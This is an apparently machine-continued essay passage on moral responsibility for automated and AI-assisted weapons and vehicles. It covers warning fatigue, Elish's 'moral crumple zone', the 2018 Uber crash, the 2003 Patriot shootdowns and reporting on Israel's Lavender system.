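The design of a warning makes a large difference to whether people heed it. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33 percent of Firefox's. The browsers had different users and different ways of remembering earlier choices, so the wording alone may not explain the gap. Still, the study is evidence that people don't ignore all warnings regardless of design.

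Warning fatigue is most likely with the screens the advisor shows before a mission, since an operator may see nearly the same obligations every day. Operators should pay more attention to its warnings before an override, provided those warnings are rare and usually right. Otherwise they will come to dismiss them, as doctors dismiss irrelevant alerts. Keeping the governor's map accurate may therefore do more to get operators to read the warnings than adding another box to click.

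An army could also test whether operators read the screens by planting unlawful missions among their real ones, with the weapon disabled. Airport security software tests screeners in a similar way, sometimes inserting a false image of a weapon into an X-ray of a bag. An operator who accepted 19 of 20 planted missions would not be reading the screens, so his signature on a real mission would be poor evidence that he had understood it.

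Reading the machine's advice does not make operators responsible if they have no real alternative to following it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI, participants who had no choice felt less responsible than those who had one. The paper argues that it would be unreasonable to hold someone morally responsible if the AI left only one suitable option. A compulsory signature may therefore not even make operators feel responsible, which Arkin and colleagues hoped would make them careful.

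### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had repeatedly changed its classification of her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had neglected her job, but Uber had given her the tedious task of watching,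 alone, a car that usually drove itself, and had removed a safeguard against her inattention.

Experiments on driving give mixed results on whether people prefer to blame the human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which participants blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both members had made mistakes, and another, by Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more. In Kneer and Christen's experiment, participants gave the extra responsibility to a general far from the scene, so the public does not always blame the nearest human. That person may be at greater risk of blame inside an institution that has to protect its equipment, its contracts and its senior staff.

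A responsibility advisor could add to this risk if, like the prototype, it took a signature only from the operator. People tend to blame one party less when they blame another more, so publicizing that signature could divert attention from everyone else.

Two cases allow a comparison with what has happened in war, though neither involves a fully autonomous weapon. The Patriot air defense system can fire automatically in one mode, but a crew supervises it. The Israeli system known as Lavender does not fire at all.

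### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The battery tried to contact the aircraft's identification transponder but received no reply. The inquiry thought the transponder had probably lost power.

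The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a direct link to the wider air defense network that might have helped them identify the aircraft. Their training had focused on recognizing threats rather than false alarms. They believed a missile was coming toward them, and they fired.

Before the F/A-18 was shot down, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, apparently without intending it to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, the system could fire without a further command. No one had time to check whether the supposed missile was an aircraft. This shooting came closer than the first to an engagement by an autonomous weapon.

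A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had launched only a handful of ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone. The task force recommended that operators be more involved.

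No member of the Patriot crews is publicly known to have faced criminal charges over either shooting. The published inquiries attributed the deaths mainly to the system's criteria and identification equipment, and to training and procedures. The crews therefore do not appear to have become a moral crumple zone, at least officially. But blaming procedures can also spare the people who wrote them. Whoever approved such broad criteria, or deployed a battery in crowded airspace without its communications equipment, had far more time to think than the crew did.

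It would have been unfair to put most of the blame for the loss of the Tornado on the people who shot it down. They had one source of information and a minute to use it, and they had been trained to believe it. A responsibility advisor could have recorded that they knew the rules of engagement, but ignorance of the rules did not cause the error. Self-defense against an incoming missile was lawful, and they mistakenly believed the Tornado was one.

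### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system used machine learning to rate how likely individual residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

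According to these officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system about 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The officers also said the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

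The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

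Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also say the investigation was probably wrong that operators had only seconds to decide. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were prepared to accept.

Nobody outside the Israeli military can settle this disagreement without records showing who checked each target, how long they spent and what evidence they checked it against. No analyst or commander is publicly known to have been prosecuted over a strike based on Lavender.

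If the officers' account is correct, automation bias explains only part of what happened, because an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name because his superiors expect it is following their policy rather than trusting the machine too much by mistake. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction and hold senior levels responsible for instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The people who accepted a 10 percent error rate and set the limits on civilian deaths would then deserve most of the blame. An analyst who knew how little he was checking would deserve some too, since he could at least have objected.

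If the military's account is correct, analysts had the time and the duty to verify each target. They would be responsible for careless checks, and their commanders for any failure to supervise them. Neither account describes the kind of responsibility gap Sparrow had in mind, because people decided how much to trust the system and approved the strikes.
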